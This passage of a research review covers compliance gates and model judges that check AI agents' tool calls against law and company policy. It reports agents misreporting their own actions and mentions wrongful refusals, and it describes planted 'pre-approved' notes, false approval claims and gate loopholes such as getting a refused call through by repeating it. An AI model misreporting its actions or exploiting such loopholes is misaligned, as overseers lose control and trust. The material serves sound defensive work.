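Some errors concern the logic of duties itself. In standard deontic logic, anything obligatory is also permitted, which is logically equivalent to saying that anything not permitted is not obligatory. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two Llama 3 models and Phi-4 on such inferences. The models tended to accept the inference from "not permitted" to "not obligatory", but most of them did poorly on the inference from "obligatory" to "permitted".

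The wording explains part of this. One test item asks whether "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health". GPT-4o answered that it doesn't, because "can choose to" suggests the person may also decline. That seems right in ordinary English, so a test can count a difference in meaning as an error in logic. Company policies have the same ambiguity when they say an agent "may" do something.

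Another pattern matters more for a gate. Suppose Mia must submit assignments if she is a first-year student, but she isn't one. It would be a mistake to conclude that she has no duty to submit them, because another rule may impose one. A gate that made this mistake would release an invoice for deletion as soon as the tax law's retention period ended, even if a court order still covered it. GPT-4o did worse on this pattern than on patterns without negation. It also did worse on the logic questions when the statements contradicted common sense (72 percent) than when they agreed with it (94 percent).

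In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to everyday sentences that impose no duty. GPT-4o classified 2 percent of the sentences as expressing an obligation before the change and 98 percent after it. On a scale of obligation from 0 to 5, people's average rating rose from 1.90 to 3.33, and GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90. The effect remained when the researchers replaced the question about whether a sentence expresses a duty, which naturally draws attention to its verb, with one about whether it "mandates compliance in all cases". Prompts that combined examples with worked reasoning reduced the effect.

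A gate has to distinguish how a sentence is worded from whether its source has authority. "You must delete my invoices today" in a customer's email doesn't create a duty by itself, but a plainly worded clause in a statute may. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so it is uncertain how large these effects are in current models.

### Rules that nobody mentions

The clearest evidence on noticing a further rule comes from the study of Chinese judgments that Bae cites. In 2021, China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes. The old law usually still governs events from before that date, with some exceptions. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, gave nine models the facts and claims from judgments issued between 2022 and 2024 and asked which provisions applied, and in which version. For each case they calculated

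$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{provisions on which model and court agree, including the version}}{\text{provisions that either of them selected}}$$

All nine models scored above 70 percent when the new law, the Civil Code, governed the case and below 25 percent when the old law did. In most errors, the models applied the Civil Code to a case under the old law. They did this even though they scored 88 to 100 percent when asked which version of the law a provision came from, and above 80 percent on questions about the transitional rules, though there were only 16 of those.

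A short hint about the timing of laws improved scores on old-law cases. The ranges cover different settings for how long the model reasons.

| Model | No hint | Weak hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1–3% | 10–13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13–15% | 47–50% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 8–24% | 42–47% |

Longer reasoning without a hint was less dependable. It helped GPT-5.4, but Qwen3-30B's score fell from 29 percent to 2 percent when its reasoning mode was on. The official answers are the provisions that each court cited, and courts can make wrong or debatable choices, but that can hardly explain a gap this large.

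A company can use the same remedy by adding a fixed list of questions to the prompt, such as whether the law has changed since the invoice was issued and whether any lawsuit concerns this customer. The model then doesn't have to raise these issues itself, but the list covers only the issues its author thought of.

*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability more directly. It adds a fact to a criminal case that should make another statute apply, then checks whether the model's list of statutes changes accordingly. For example, an earlier conviction within the past five years should add the provision on repeat offenders. The 3,622 altered cases average less than a tenth the length of the real ones, so the new fact is probably easy to spot. All the statutes come from one country's criminal law. A company could build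 a similar test from its own files by adding one sentence about a pending lawsuit to a case where deletion would otherwise be lawful.

Models also have to recognise when one legal text changes the effect of another. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of EU acts in which one repeals, corrects, completes or extends the other, or makes it obsolete. They then altered the supplied documents, for example by changing a date, an exception or the rank of a provision. The models tended to follow the altered text even though their instructions allowed them to disregard misleading material, and larger models were more prone to this. Most of the models tested were fairly small, and the largest commercial one was Gemini 2.5 Flash. A gate should take its rules from a store that neither the agent nor outside parties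 can edit, because a model that faithfully follows the law it is given will also follow a forged exception.

### The same question in other words

A gate's verdict should not change because somebody rephrased the request. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 experiment by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win a series of hypothetical disputes. They repeated each question word for word, with the randomness setting at zero. Some models still gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions.

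More recent results look more consistent. GPT-5 never varied its answer within a version of the accident case, and its score stayed at 100 percent when the instructions said it was in an experiment. Paraphrasing the tax cases changed the average direct score by less than one point, although GPT-5.2's score rose by six points. But Molfetta and colleagues found that superficial format changes, such as different labels for the answer options, still affected the models they tested. The improvement may come from newer models or from questions with clearer answers, and these experiments don't separate the two.

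### Conflicts between rule systems

Among these experiments, only the accident case involves a conflict between the laws of two jurisdictions. It tests whether models can apply law they are given, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did so perfectly. The Chinese judgments test whether models can recall the law and notice a conflict between old and new law within one country. The questions on EU acts also concern a single legal order. None of the experiments measures whether a model notices, without being prompted, that a second country's law applies to an action. *LexGenius* (2025), a benchmark of legal ability, includes resolving conflicts between norms and recognising how court procedures differ between jurisdictions among its skills. Neither is quite the same as recognising that two countries' laws bind one company at once.

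Even within one country, a model may have to combine a specific statute with a general one instead of applying only the specific one. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* points out that specific statutes often borrow parts of a general one, sometimes only "where applicable".

In the accident case, one state's law also always prevails. GPT-5 had to answer "Kansas" or "Nebraska" and could not report that both laws applied and no decision would satisfy them. A test for the customer's record would have to allow that answer. It could use one message and vary whether the customer has a valid right to erasure and whether the US court order covers the message. If both are true and no exception applies, the correct answer is that the duties conflict. If a model answered "keep" in that version, the agent would not destroy evidence, but the company would not learn that it is breaching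 the GDPR.

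## Language models as judges of an agent's actions

Rules in an agent's instructions are a weak safeguard because a persuasive customer or planted text can lead the agent to ignore them. A learned checker therefore uses a model judge, a separate language-model call made outside the agent, to decide whether a planned action complies with the rules. The judge may run on the same model as the agent, but its only task is to check compliance.

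Separating the judge from the agent seems to help even when both run on the same model. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, running each task four times and counting the tasks that the agent got right every time. With the policy in its instructions, the agent got 23 right. When the software returned each proposed change to the agent for a second look, it got 25 right. With a separate judge that received the same policy and checklist, it got 29 right. The differences are a few tasks, and a better self-check prompt might have done as well as the judge.

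### How often agents break rules

Agents break rules often during ordinary work, but the measured rates depend heavily on what counts as a violation. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) expands 60 harmless requests into 600 variants. The requests cover data protection, copyright, competition, discrimination, consumer protection and scientific misconduct, and an agent can carry out each one lawfully or unlawfully. A program compares the arguments of the agent's tool calls with a rubric that cites EU law. The share of runs without an illegal argument ranged from 38.1 percent for Qwen3 14B to 55.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-4.1 at 49.5 percent. Larger models did not do consistently better.

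These figures may overstate the problem, because the benchmark drops any run in which the agent didn't call the necessary tool. An agent that stopped to ask a sensible question therefore got no credit. In the worst category, the benchmark dropped about 70 percent of runs. The models also date from 2025.

Other violations don't show in the final result. In *CXBENCH*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a customer who phones a US bank to report an unauthorised transaction. If the bank requires written confirmation, under a federal rule it must tell the customer so and supply the address. Two agents can file identical disputes even if only one gave this notice. The benchmark has 120 tasks in banking, telecoms, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits, and it scores the result and the procedure separately. Seven models reached the right result in 69.3 percent of 840 runs,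 but did so while following the required procedure in only 13.8 percent. One failed item, however minor, fails the whole procedure. Software engineers, not lawyers, reviewed how the rules were turned into test criteria.

Pressure to finish a task can make compliance harder. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents *MAC-Bench*, a benchmark that turns texts such as the GDPR, the EU AI Act and China's data protection law into rules that a program can check. Language models then build a simulated workplace around each rule and add pressure from a senior executive, a deadline, an emotional appeal or vague wording. The pressure ranges from a neutral request at level 0 to a long story at level 5 that combines a command, a deadline and a personal stake. A program audits everything the agent did and any steps it skipped. Zhao and colleagues report a pervasive trade-off between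 task success and compliance in frontier models. The benchmark's map of the rules records which ones cannot be satisfied together, but its scenarios test conflicts between a rule and the agent's task, not between two rules.

The lowest violation rates come from *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026), which tests agents in a simulated bank. The bank's 11 groups of rules paraphrase EU law on matters such as consumer credit, payments and money laundering. Four open-weight models each handled 156 cases in five setups, for a total of 3,120 conversations. A program scored the executed actions and the messages, counting violations and wrongful refusals separately. When the agent had the whole manual in its instructions and called tools one at a time, it broke a rule in 9.6 percent of conversations. Adding an impatient customer and a reminder about satisfaction targets raised the violation rate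 across all setups only from 8.8 to 9.7 percent, which could be chance. However, the pressure was much milder than at the upper levels of MAC-Bench.

Lichkovski and colleagues added the relevant EU articles to Gemini 2.5 Flash's instructions and told it to comply, but its share of lawful runs hardly changed. They tested only this model, and a moderate improvement could fall within the margin of error of about nine points. Huyut compared putting the manual in the agent's instructions with making the agent search for the relevant section. The violation rate was slightly higher with search, at 11.5 percent, but the difference could be due to chance. The rate was 17.1 percent when the search failed to return a relevant section, against 10.3 percent when it succeeded. An agent therefore seems to need the rule's text, but having it doesn't guarantee compliance. A manual that says what staff should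 do may also be easier to follow than a statute.

### What a judge reads and returns

Google's semantic governance policies, which apply plain-English rules without translating them into code, were in preview in November 2026. A check has five steps:

1. The agent's model proposes a tool call. A gateway intercepts the reply and looks up the rules for that agent.
2. The gateway sends the judge the proposed call, the user's request, the conversation so far, the list of tools and the rules.
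3. The judge decides whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules. The call has to pass both tests, although an administrator can switch off the test of the user's intent.
4. The judge returns ALLOW or DENY, with a short explanation that goes into a log.
5. If the verdict is ALLOW, the reply reaches the agent unchanged. If it is DENY, the system replaces the tool call with a denial message, so the tool never runs and the agent can explain the refusal to the user.

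*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of a finance team's agent that can search files, send email and delete drafts. The agent's one rule is that quarterly results may go only to company addresses before the earnings release, no matter how urgent the request is or how senior the person asking is. The judge allows an email to the company's controller but denies one to an outside investor with a copy to a personal Gmail address. In a third case, the agent reads a planning document containing a hidden instruction to delete the drafts in a folder. The judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it.

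Google also warns, "Because verdicts come from an LLM, which is probabilistic, they may vary," and recommends a trial period before enforcement. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* explains that during this trial the system logs every verdict but blocks nothing. A company can read the log to see which lawful calls the judge would have blocked, but someone also has to read the allowed calls to find any unlawful ones the judge missed.

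Having only two possible verdicts is a limitation when rules conflict. Suppose the company from the running example writes one rule to erase a customer's messages on a valid request and another to keep all messages covered by the US court order. Google Cloud advises customers to avoid contradictory rules, which is good advice for spending limits, but the company can't follow it here. The judge would probably answer DENY. Its explanation might mention the conflict, but the verdict would be the same as for a missing identity check.

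### A checklist for each tool

PolicyGuard, the system that Kang and colleagues tested, uses a judge to check each call to a tool that changes data before the call runs. It doesn't check lookups. In one version, the judge receives the proposed call, the conversation and the raw text of the policy. In the other, it also receives a checklist for that tool, which a language model wrote in advance from the policy. The checklist for booking a flight might cover whether the agent offered insurance and whether the customer confirmed after seeing a full summary.

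The judge marks each item as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. When it blocks a call, it writes up to three sentences on what is missing and what the agent should do next. The software removes the rejected call and gives the agent this message instead. The table shows the percentage of airline tasks that agents got right in all four attempts. In each case, the judge ran on the same model as the agent. ToolGuard is a set of Python checks that a model generated from the policy, and they do not read the conversation.

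| Agent | No check | ToolGuard | Judge, raw policy | Judge, policy and checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46 | 52 | 48 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 58 | 74 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 44 | 50 | 60 |

Giving the judge only the raw policy raised each model's score by one task. Using the checklist added two to five more, a gain that Kang and colleagues do not regard as statistically established. The clearest improvement was in refusals. With the checklist, all three agents refused in every attempt on the 24 tasks where they should refuse. Without a judge, they did so on 18, 23 and 18 of those tasks. On the other 26 tasks, which require a change, the judge did not worsen results but helped little. GPT-5.4 got only five of them right in every attempt, with or without the judge.

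Kang and colleagues also removed parts of the judge's input. Without the customer's and agent's messages, the judge approved no changes in 104 attempts at tasks that required a change. With the messages and checklist but no policy text, it blocked 60 percent of calls instead of 44 percent. In that version, the judge also had to block a call whenever any checklist item was unmet, so the missing text may not explain the whole increase.

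A short proof shows why the conversation matters. Let $A$ be the proposed call and $H$ everything that happened before it. Let $Y$ be 1 if the call complies and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p(H, A)$ be the probability that it complies given both. A check that reads only the call produces an estimate $g(A)$, and its average squared error is at least

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(H,A)\,(1-p(H,A))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(p(H,A) \mid A)\big]$$

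The first term is the uncertainty that remains with the full history, and the second is the error added by ignoring the history. Suppose an agent often proposes the same booking call, and the customer has confirmed it half the time. The history shows whether the customer confirmed, so the first term is 0. The second is ¼, the error from always answering "50 percent". The proof applies to any check that ignores the history, whether it is code or a model. Code can read a log of identity checks, but it has more trouble working out from a conversation whether somebody agreed to something.

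### Following the whole procedure

A judge that runs only when the agent changes data can miss most of a procedure. In τ²-bench's telecoms tasks, the agent often has to guide customers through repairs on their own phones. It should diagnose the problem, give an instruction and verify the result, in that order, and it can do all of this without changing the company's data.

*PolicyGuide*, from the same researchers, addresses this by having a model convert the policy into a graph of steps before the agent starts work. The researchers checked the graphs by hand. Each time the customer writes, the judge reads the conversation and a record of each request's progress through the graph. It moves past every step whose condition holds and stops at the first one whose condition doesn't. The agent receives that step as advice. Ordinary software stores the position, so no model has to remember it through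 a long conversation. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.4 got right in all four attempts.

| | No judge | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Retail | 59.6 | 60.5 | 61.4 |
| Telecoms | 19.3 | 20.2 | 61.4 |

PolicyGuard's gains in retail and telecoms are only one task out of 114 in each area. PolicyGuide's large gain in telecoms fits the policy there, since 54 percent of its requirements concern the order of steps, compared with under 5 percent in the other two areas. On a subset of 40 telecoms tasks, the agent scored 25 percent without help, 32.5 percent with the graph in its own instructions, 35 percent with an outside judge that had only the raw policy, and 67.5 percent with an outside judge that had the graph. The graph and the separate judge therefore seem to work much better together than either does alone.

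Two of the researchers also listed, in order, the steps a correct telecoms conversation needs, first separately and then together. The agent guided by PolicyGuide reached the right result by the right procedure in 56.2 percent of 160 runs, compared with 17.5 percent without a judge and 13.1 percent with PolicyGuard.

The tested version is a weak gate, however. After each customer message, the software removes the first change that the judge has not authorised, then lets later ones through until the customer writes again, so an agent can get a refused call executed by immediately repeating it. The system also lets the agent carry on if the judge fails. Both choices keep conversations moving, but for an irreversible action such as `delete_record`, the company would need a gate that keeps refusing unauthorised calls.

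### Training a model on legal cases

The judges described so far are general models that read the rules each time. A company could instead train a smaller model on examples of lawful and unlawful conduct. In *Safety Compliance*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B this way for the EU AI Act and the GDPR. They arranged each law as a tree, with general provisions at the top and specific clauses at the bottom. For every path from top to bottom, they had DeepSeek-V3.1 write one case of prohibited conduct and one of permitted conduct. This produced 1,684 cases for the AI Act and 1,012 for the GDPR, half for training and half for testing.

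Qwen3-8B first learned to imitate DeepSeek's written reasoning about such cases. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, then refined it. For a response $o$ to a case $q$, the reward was

$$R(o \mid q) = R_{\text{format}}(o)\,\big(R_{\text{comply}}(o \mid q) + \alpha\big)$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response has the required format, $R_{\text{comply}}$ is 1 if the verdict is correct, and $\alpha$ is a constant. A response in the wrong format gets no reward, even if the verdict is correct. The resulting model, Compliance Reasoner, raised average accuracy by 10.45 points on the AI Act cases and 11.85 points on the GDPR cases.

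DeepSeek wrote both the test cases and the reasoning that the model learned to imitate, so some of this gain probably reflects agreement with DeepSeek. Three doctoral students rated samples of the cases above 95 percent for realism, relevance and fit with the law. These ratings support the quality of the cases, but they don't show whether the verdicts match a court's. The reward also doesn't depend on the reasoning, so a model can earn it while overlooking a rule. Each case is based on one path through one law, so the method doesn't teach the model what to do when the GDPR and a US court order conflict. Amending a law would also require new training cases.

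*ToolSafe*, which Kang and colleagues list among related systems, applies the same idea to tool calls. It uses reinforcement learning to train a model that checks each step an agent takes, but the model scores general safety and does not reason about a policy.

### Where judges fail

Some variation in verdicts is hard to avoid. With PolicyGuard, GPT-5.4 got airline tasks right in 71 percent of single attempts, but it got only 58 percent of tasks right in all four attempts. The agent and the simulated customer also vary between attempts, so variation in the judge explains only part of this gap. Variation matters most when an agent can try again. If a judge wrongly allows a certain call with probability $\varepsilon$, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts gets through is $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k$. With an error rate of 5 percent, that chance is about 40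 percent over ten attempts. Real errors are probably not independent, but a company can still limit the risk by having its software store each refusal and apply it until something relevant changes.

A judge also can't use facts that nobody gave it. In the quarterly results example, Google tells customers to write the earnings date into the agent's instructions. If the customer later moves the date without updating the instructions, the judge will apply the rule to the wrong period. Even a fact in the conversation may not reach the judge, because PolicyGuard shortens messages longer than 1,500 characters.

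The judge can also make the opposite mistake and treat a statement as a fact. In an example from Google Cloud, a rule requires a manager's approval, and the user writes that a named vice president has approved the budget. The judge finds this in the conversation and allows the marketing campaign, although nobody has asked the vice president. PolicyGuard's strict prompt guards against this by telling the judge to trust only values that tools have confirmed.

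The agent's own messages are also unreliable. In 26 percent of the violations in Huyut's study, the agent told the customer it had not taken an action that it had just taken. A judge that reads only the conversation would have been misled by these messages, so it also needs the record of tool calls.

Outsiders can also write text meant to influence the judge directly. Kang and colleagues tested this on the 24 airline tasks that call for refusal, using false claims that a supervisor had approved the request, false claims that someone had verified the customer's identity, and a note planted in tool results saying the action was "pre-approved". Without an attack, the agent with the checklist judge got all 24 tasks right in every attempt. Under the three attacks it got 21, 23 and 22 right, compared with 18, 17 and 16 for the agent alone. Two changes got past the judge in the runs with the planted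 note, but neither resulted from the note. These attacks used fixed text, however, and an attacker who knew about the judge could write a message aimed at its checklist.

A judge misses some of an agent's errors because it makes the same ones. In one of Huyut's setups, a reviewer running on the same model as the agent read every proposed change and message. It cut violations from 9.6 to 6.4 percent without increasing wrongful refusals, contrary to Huyut's prediction. It helped most with claims about unauthorised payments, where correct cases rose from 68.8 to 87.5 percent. In cases about the 14-day period for withdrawing from a credit agreement, 66.7 percent were correct with or without the reviewer, probably because both copies of the model miscounted the days. In an easier pilot, where customers gave the number of days instead of dates, at least 97 percent of cases were correct in every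 setup. Shared errors in date arithmetic are another reason to calculate an invoice's retention period in code.

The benefit also differed between models. The reviewer raised the share of correct cases from 84.6 to 92.9 percent for deepseek-v4-flash and left it at 92.3 percent for gemma-4-31b. Qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first of the four models with a reviewer and last when it had to search for the policy, although the models' margins of error overlap. A company should test the agent and judge together, in the arrangement it plans to use.

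Every check costs money and takes time. Huyut's reviewer increased the number of input tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for, by a factor of about 1.8. In Google's sample log, approving one refund used 1,859 tokens. PolicyGuide's judge costs about 40 cents per conversation, which is little for a disputed payment but a lot for a routine question. With a compiler such as NOMOS, by contrast, translating the policy is a one-time cost. Kang and colleagues tried a cheaper judge, GPT-5.4-mini, with the larger GPT-5.4 as the agent. This cut the cost of an attempt by about 13 percent, but the share of airline tasks that the agent always got right fell from 58 to 52 percent, which was still higher than with no judge.

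### Words that code cannot match

Suppose a company's policy requires a customer's explicit confirmation before the agent deletes anything, and the customer writes, "Yes, that's the right account, but let me download my invoices first." A program that looks for "yes" would allow the deletion. Kang and colleagues note that one published rule-based monitor uses keyword lists like this for the airline policy. A language model can recognize that the customer has confirmed the account and asked the agent to wait. This difficulty is common in PolicyGuard's airline policy, where 29 of 43 requirements depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results.

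A rule's wording is sometimes ambiguous. Suppose the finance agent proposes to email an outside investor before the earnings release, and the message reads, "I wouldn't sell before Thursday if I were you." A filter that searches for revenue numbers would pass the email, which contains no figures and no attachment. A judge that has the conversation can connect the hint with the results file that the agent opened a minute earlier, and would probably deny the call. But "unreleased quarterly results" could mean only the figures or anything that reveals whether they are good, so the judge has to choose a reading and may choose differently next time.

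Benchmarks tend to avoid cases that depend on a disputed word because these are hard to score. EU-Agent-Bench mostly limits tool arguments to fixed options so that a program can grade them. CXBench does include requirements such as avoiding misleading promises, but Yu and colleagues need another language model to grade them. High scores on clear rules are therefore weak evidence of how reliably a judge handles a disputed word.

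Google Cloud advises replacing words like "reasonable" or "expensive" with specific numbers. No number can define a hint about earnings, but the finance team can resolve the main ambiguity in the rule by adding that it covers any suggestion that the results are better or worse than investors expect. The judge then only has to recognise such a suggestion, however the agent phrases it.

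## Combining fixed checks with model judgment

Code is better than a language model at comparing dates but worse at recognising a hint about unreleased earnings. Many rules need both kinds of check. For example, under the airline's policy in τ²-bench, a cancellation depends partly on how many hours ago the customer booked and partly on whether the customer has agreed to the details. Hybrid checkers therefore split the work between code and a model, and the errors that remain depend on how they split it.

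### Three ways to split the work

A model can draft the rules before deployment, and code can then enforce them without a model at runtime, as in NOMOS. Drafting errors can still affect what the code allows. For example, if the model drafts a company's retention rule for invoices and leaves out credit notes, the code will let the agent delete every credit note, and the log will show only ordinary approvals.

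A model can also extract the facts and leave the decision to a solver, as in the tax tests of Kordjamshidi and colleagues. The solver makes no mistakes in logic, but it relies on the facts the model extracted. Suppose a customer writes, "I never got that refund, so expect to hear from my lawyer," and the model records the message as unrelated to a legal claim. From that error, the solver will correctly derive a duty to erase the message, and the company will lose evidence.

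Finally, code can settle some conditions of a rule while a model judge decides the rest. The judge can still be wrong about its own conditions, and somebody may have given code a condition that needs judgment. It is tempting to think that two checkers must at least catch more violations than one. Let $a_c$ and $a_j$ be the probabilities that the code and the judge miss a violation, and let $b_c$ and $b_j$ be the probabilities that they object to a lawful call. If both check every condition and their errors are independent, then

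$$P(\text{wrongful allow}) = a_c\,a_j \qquad P(\text{wrongful block}) = 1-(1-b_c)(1-b_j)$$

If every error rate is 5 percent, that gives 0.25 percent wrongful allows and about 10 percent wrongful blocks. But if each condition has only one checker, no other checker can catch its misses, so the rate of wrongful allows stays at 5 percent while the wrongful blocks still add up. Splitting the conditions helps because each one can go to the checker that handles it better.

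### Remedies computed in code

Most gates can only stop a call. The system that Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, built for voice assistants in cars also works out which calls are missing. One rule in the manufacturer's policy requires the assistant to close any window that is more than 20 percent open when it turns on the air conditioning. The check has four steps:

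1. At the start of a conversation, a model compiles the rule into a tool that reads the window positions, a threshold of 20, and the call that repairs a violation.
2. The agent proposes to turn on the air conditioning and does nothing about the windows. The latest reading is 25 for the driver's window, 100 for the passenger's, and 0 and 10 for the rear windows.
3. Code estimates the state of the car after the proposed call and finds two windows above 20. It returns the draft to the agent with the two missing calls, ready to run, and the readings that justify them.
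4. The agent adds the calls. The code repeats the estimate, finds nothing missing and releases the draft.

The estimate matters because a draft can itself cause a violation. If the agent had proposed to open every window to 50 percent and turn on the air conditioning, the code would have required it to close all four windows, although only two were open too far at the time of the reading.

This approach helps with rules that require the agent to act. When the company's agent proposes `erase_profile`, a similar engine could return a complete call that sends the missing confirmation email. However, the compiled rules only compare a field with a value, so they can't require the agent to copy the customer's address before erasing the profile that contains it.

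Another 25 fixed checks test, for example, whether an identifier in a call came from an earlier tool result. If a check finds a definite problem, the draft goes straight back to the agent. Uncertain findings go to a model, which can confirm or discard them but can't add new findings or overrule definite ones. Bouchekir and colleagues write that a bad answer from this model can only cause a warning to be missed, though it could presumably also confirm a false one.

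They entered the system in a competition on CAR-bench, a benchmark for in-car assistants, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent. It made three attempts at each of 30 hidden tasks.

| | With the checks | Organisers' baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempts that succeeded | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Tasks solved every time | 53.3% | 50.0% |

The difference in the last row is a single task. The system did best on tasks where the agent had to admit that something was unavailable, solving 70 percent of them on every attempt, and worst on ambiguous requests, at 40 percent. Code can check that the agent asked a question and got a "yes", but not whether the agent should have asked. Bouchekir and colleagues also point out that the checks flag nothing when no compiled rule covers a task. Each attempt used 362,000 tokens instead of 82,000, and a turn took 19.2 seconds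 instead of 3.2.

The system favours keeping the conversation going. If a check crashes, the system treats it as having found no problem. If a revised draft still contains a definite violation after the last round, the agent revises it once more, and the system releases the result without checking it again. This may be tolerable when the agent is operating a window, but not when it is calling `delete_record`.

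### A judge that objects only when it is sure

JevAct, the system in *Think Before You Act* (2026), divides the conditions between code and a judge according to where the evidence is. Code handles what it can calculate from tool records, such as dates, amounts and counts. The judge answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer requested a cancellation or only asked about one. It is a decision model, which returns a probability for each possible answer without writing text. Before deployment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the code, 86 questions for the airline's six tools that change data, and, for each tool, a formula that combines the answers.

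An answer counts as "no" only if the judge gives "yes" a probability of 5 percent or less. The airline allows a cancellation on any of four grounds. If the formula joins four questions with "or", and $p_i$ is the probability that ground $i$ applies, the answers lead to an objection only when

$$\max(p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4) \le 0.05$$

The system blocks a call only if the judge assigns a very high probability that all four grounds fail, so uncertain cases go through and wrongful blocks stay rare. For an irreversible deletion, the company should reverse the default and block the call unless the judge assigns a high probability that the deletion is lawful.

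The airline results were mixed. The table shows the percentage of the 50 tasks that each agent solved without and with JevAct.

| Agent | At least once in three attempts | In all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 66 → 82 | 36 → 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84 → 92 | 72 → 76 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66 → 70 | 48 → 44 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 68 → 66 | 42 → 50 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 90 → 90 | 74 → 76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86 → 90 | 68 → 66 |

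One task is worth two points, so several of these score changes mean little. A test of the separate parts, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and one attempt per task, is more informative. The agent solved 50 percent of tasks without checks, 57.1 percent with only the judge's questions, 68 percent with only the code checks, and 72 percent with both. Most of the gain came from the code. Sending every proposed change back to the agent once, without checking it, left the score at 50 percent. With gpt-oss-120b as the agent, however, random objections helped as much as the full gate, so that agent seems to have benefited just from a second try.

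All eight agents tested on τ²-bench's telecoms tasks improved, with the share of tasks they solved every time rising by an average of 16.9 points. This gain did not appear when a different model played the customer.

Two design choices make JevAct weaker as a gate. After two objections to a change, the agent's next proposal runs without a check. The compiler also removed 17 of the 86 airline questions because the judge had confidently reported a violation on more than 10 percent of a tool's logged calls. This filter was meant to remove questions the judge couldn't answer well, but nobody checked whether the reported violations were real. Agents break some rules that often, so the filter can remove the questions a company needs most.

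A correct set of questions can also miss mistakes. Of 260 logged changes that the researchers labelled, 101 were incorrect, and 42 of those passed every compiled question. The questions cover the airline's policy, but many mistakes concern what the customer wanted, so an agent may book the wrong flight while complying with every rule.

### Rules with weights

Unlike the hybrids above, *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) gives each rule a weight. GPT-4o extracts rules from documents such as the EU AI Act and company handbooks and writes them as formulas in temporal logic. Software then groups the formulas by the action they concern. When an agent proposes an action, a model uses search and classification tools to decide whether each condition in the group for that action holds, and code tests the formulas.

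The final verdict comes from a probabilistic rule circuit, which compares acting with not acting. Let $W_1$ be the total weight of the rules that the agent obeys if it acts, and $W_0$ the total if it doesn't. With the facts held fixed,

$$P(\text{act}) = \frac{e^{W_1}}{e^{W_1}+e^{W_0}}$$

and the action passes if $P(\text{act}) - P(\text{not act}) \ge \varepsilon$, where the user chooses $\varepsilon$. The system learns the weights from examples labelled safe or unsafe. Chen and colleagues introduced weights because some extracted rules are inaccurate or unimportant, and treating them all as absolute would block too many safe actions.

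Weights are a poor way to settle a conflict of laws. Suppose the GDPR requires a company to erase a message that a US court order requires it to keep, and training has given the duty to erase a weight of 2 and the court order a weight of 1.5. Then $P(\text{act})$ is 0.62 and $P(\text{not act})$ is 0.38, and with $\varepsilon = 0$ the deletion passes. EU law prevails over US law because of two numbers fitted to training examples, without a lawyer having made that choice. ShieldAgent lists every rule it finds violated, so a company could send each listed breach of law to a person, whatever the overall verdict, and use the weights only for the company's own preferences.

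Chen and colleagues tested the system on about 3,000 recorded runs in six web environments, where attacks had caused an agent to break rules. The table gives averages over two types of attack. All methods used GPT-4o.

| Method | Correct verdicts | Safe runs flagged | Violated rules identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question about the whole policy | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% |
| One question per rule | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% |
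| GuardAgent, an earlier system | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% |

Asking about the rules one at a time produced the most false alarms, probably because every extra question is another chance to object wrongly.

ShieldAgent's results look weaker when it guards an agent at work. On GitLab, a site for software projects, the share of successful tasks that complied with policy rose from 22.8 to 50.7 percent, and on maps from 67.9 to 80.5 percent. About half of the successful GitLab tasks still broke a policy. The attacks in the benchmark targeted rules that had already been extracted, so the 90.1 percent does not cover rules that the extraction missed.

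### Checking the rules before deployment

AWS launched a preview of Greenlight in early December 2026. A model drafts Greenlight's rules and software enforces them. Most of what is new happens before deployment. Greenlight builds on an earlier service that converts plain-language rules into Cedar, a policy language AWS developed. AWS described that service in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025). According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway between the agent and its tools evaluates each request before allowing or denying access. According to the AWS Security Blog, the gateway blocks everything by default, and each policy allows particular calls under stated conditions.

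Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes how a team sets up Greenlight:

1. The team selects materials such as procedures, security standards and logs of tool calls.
2. A language model drafts policies from them.
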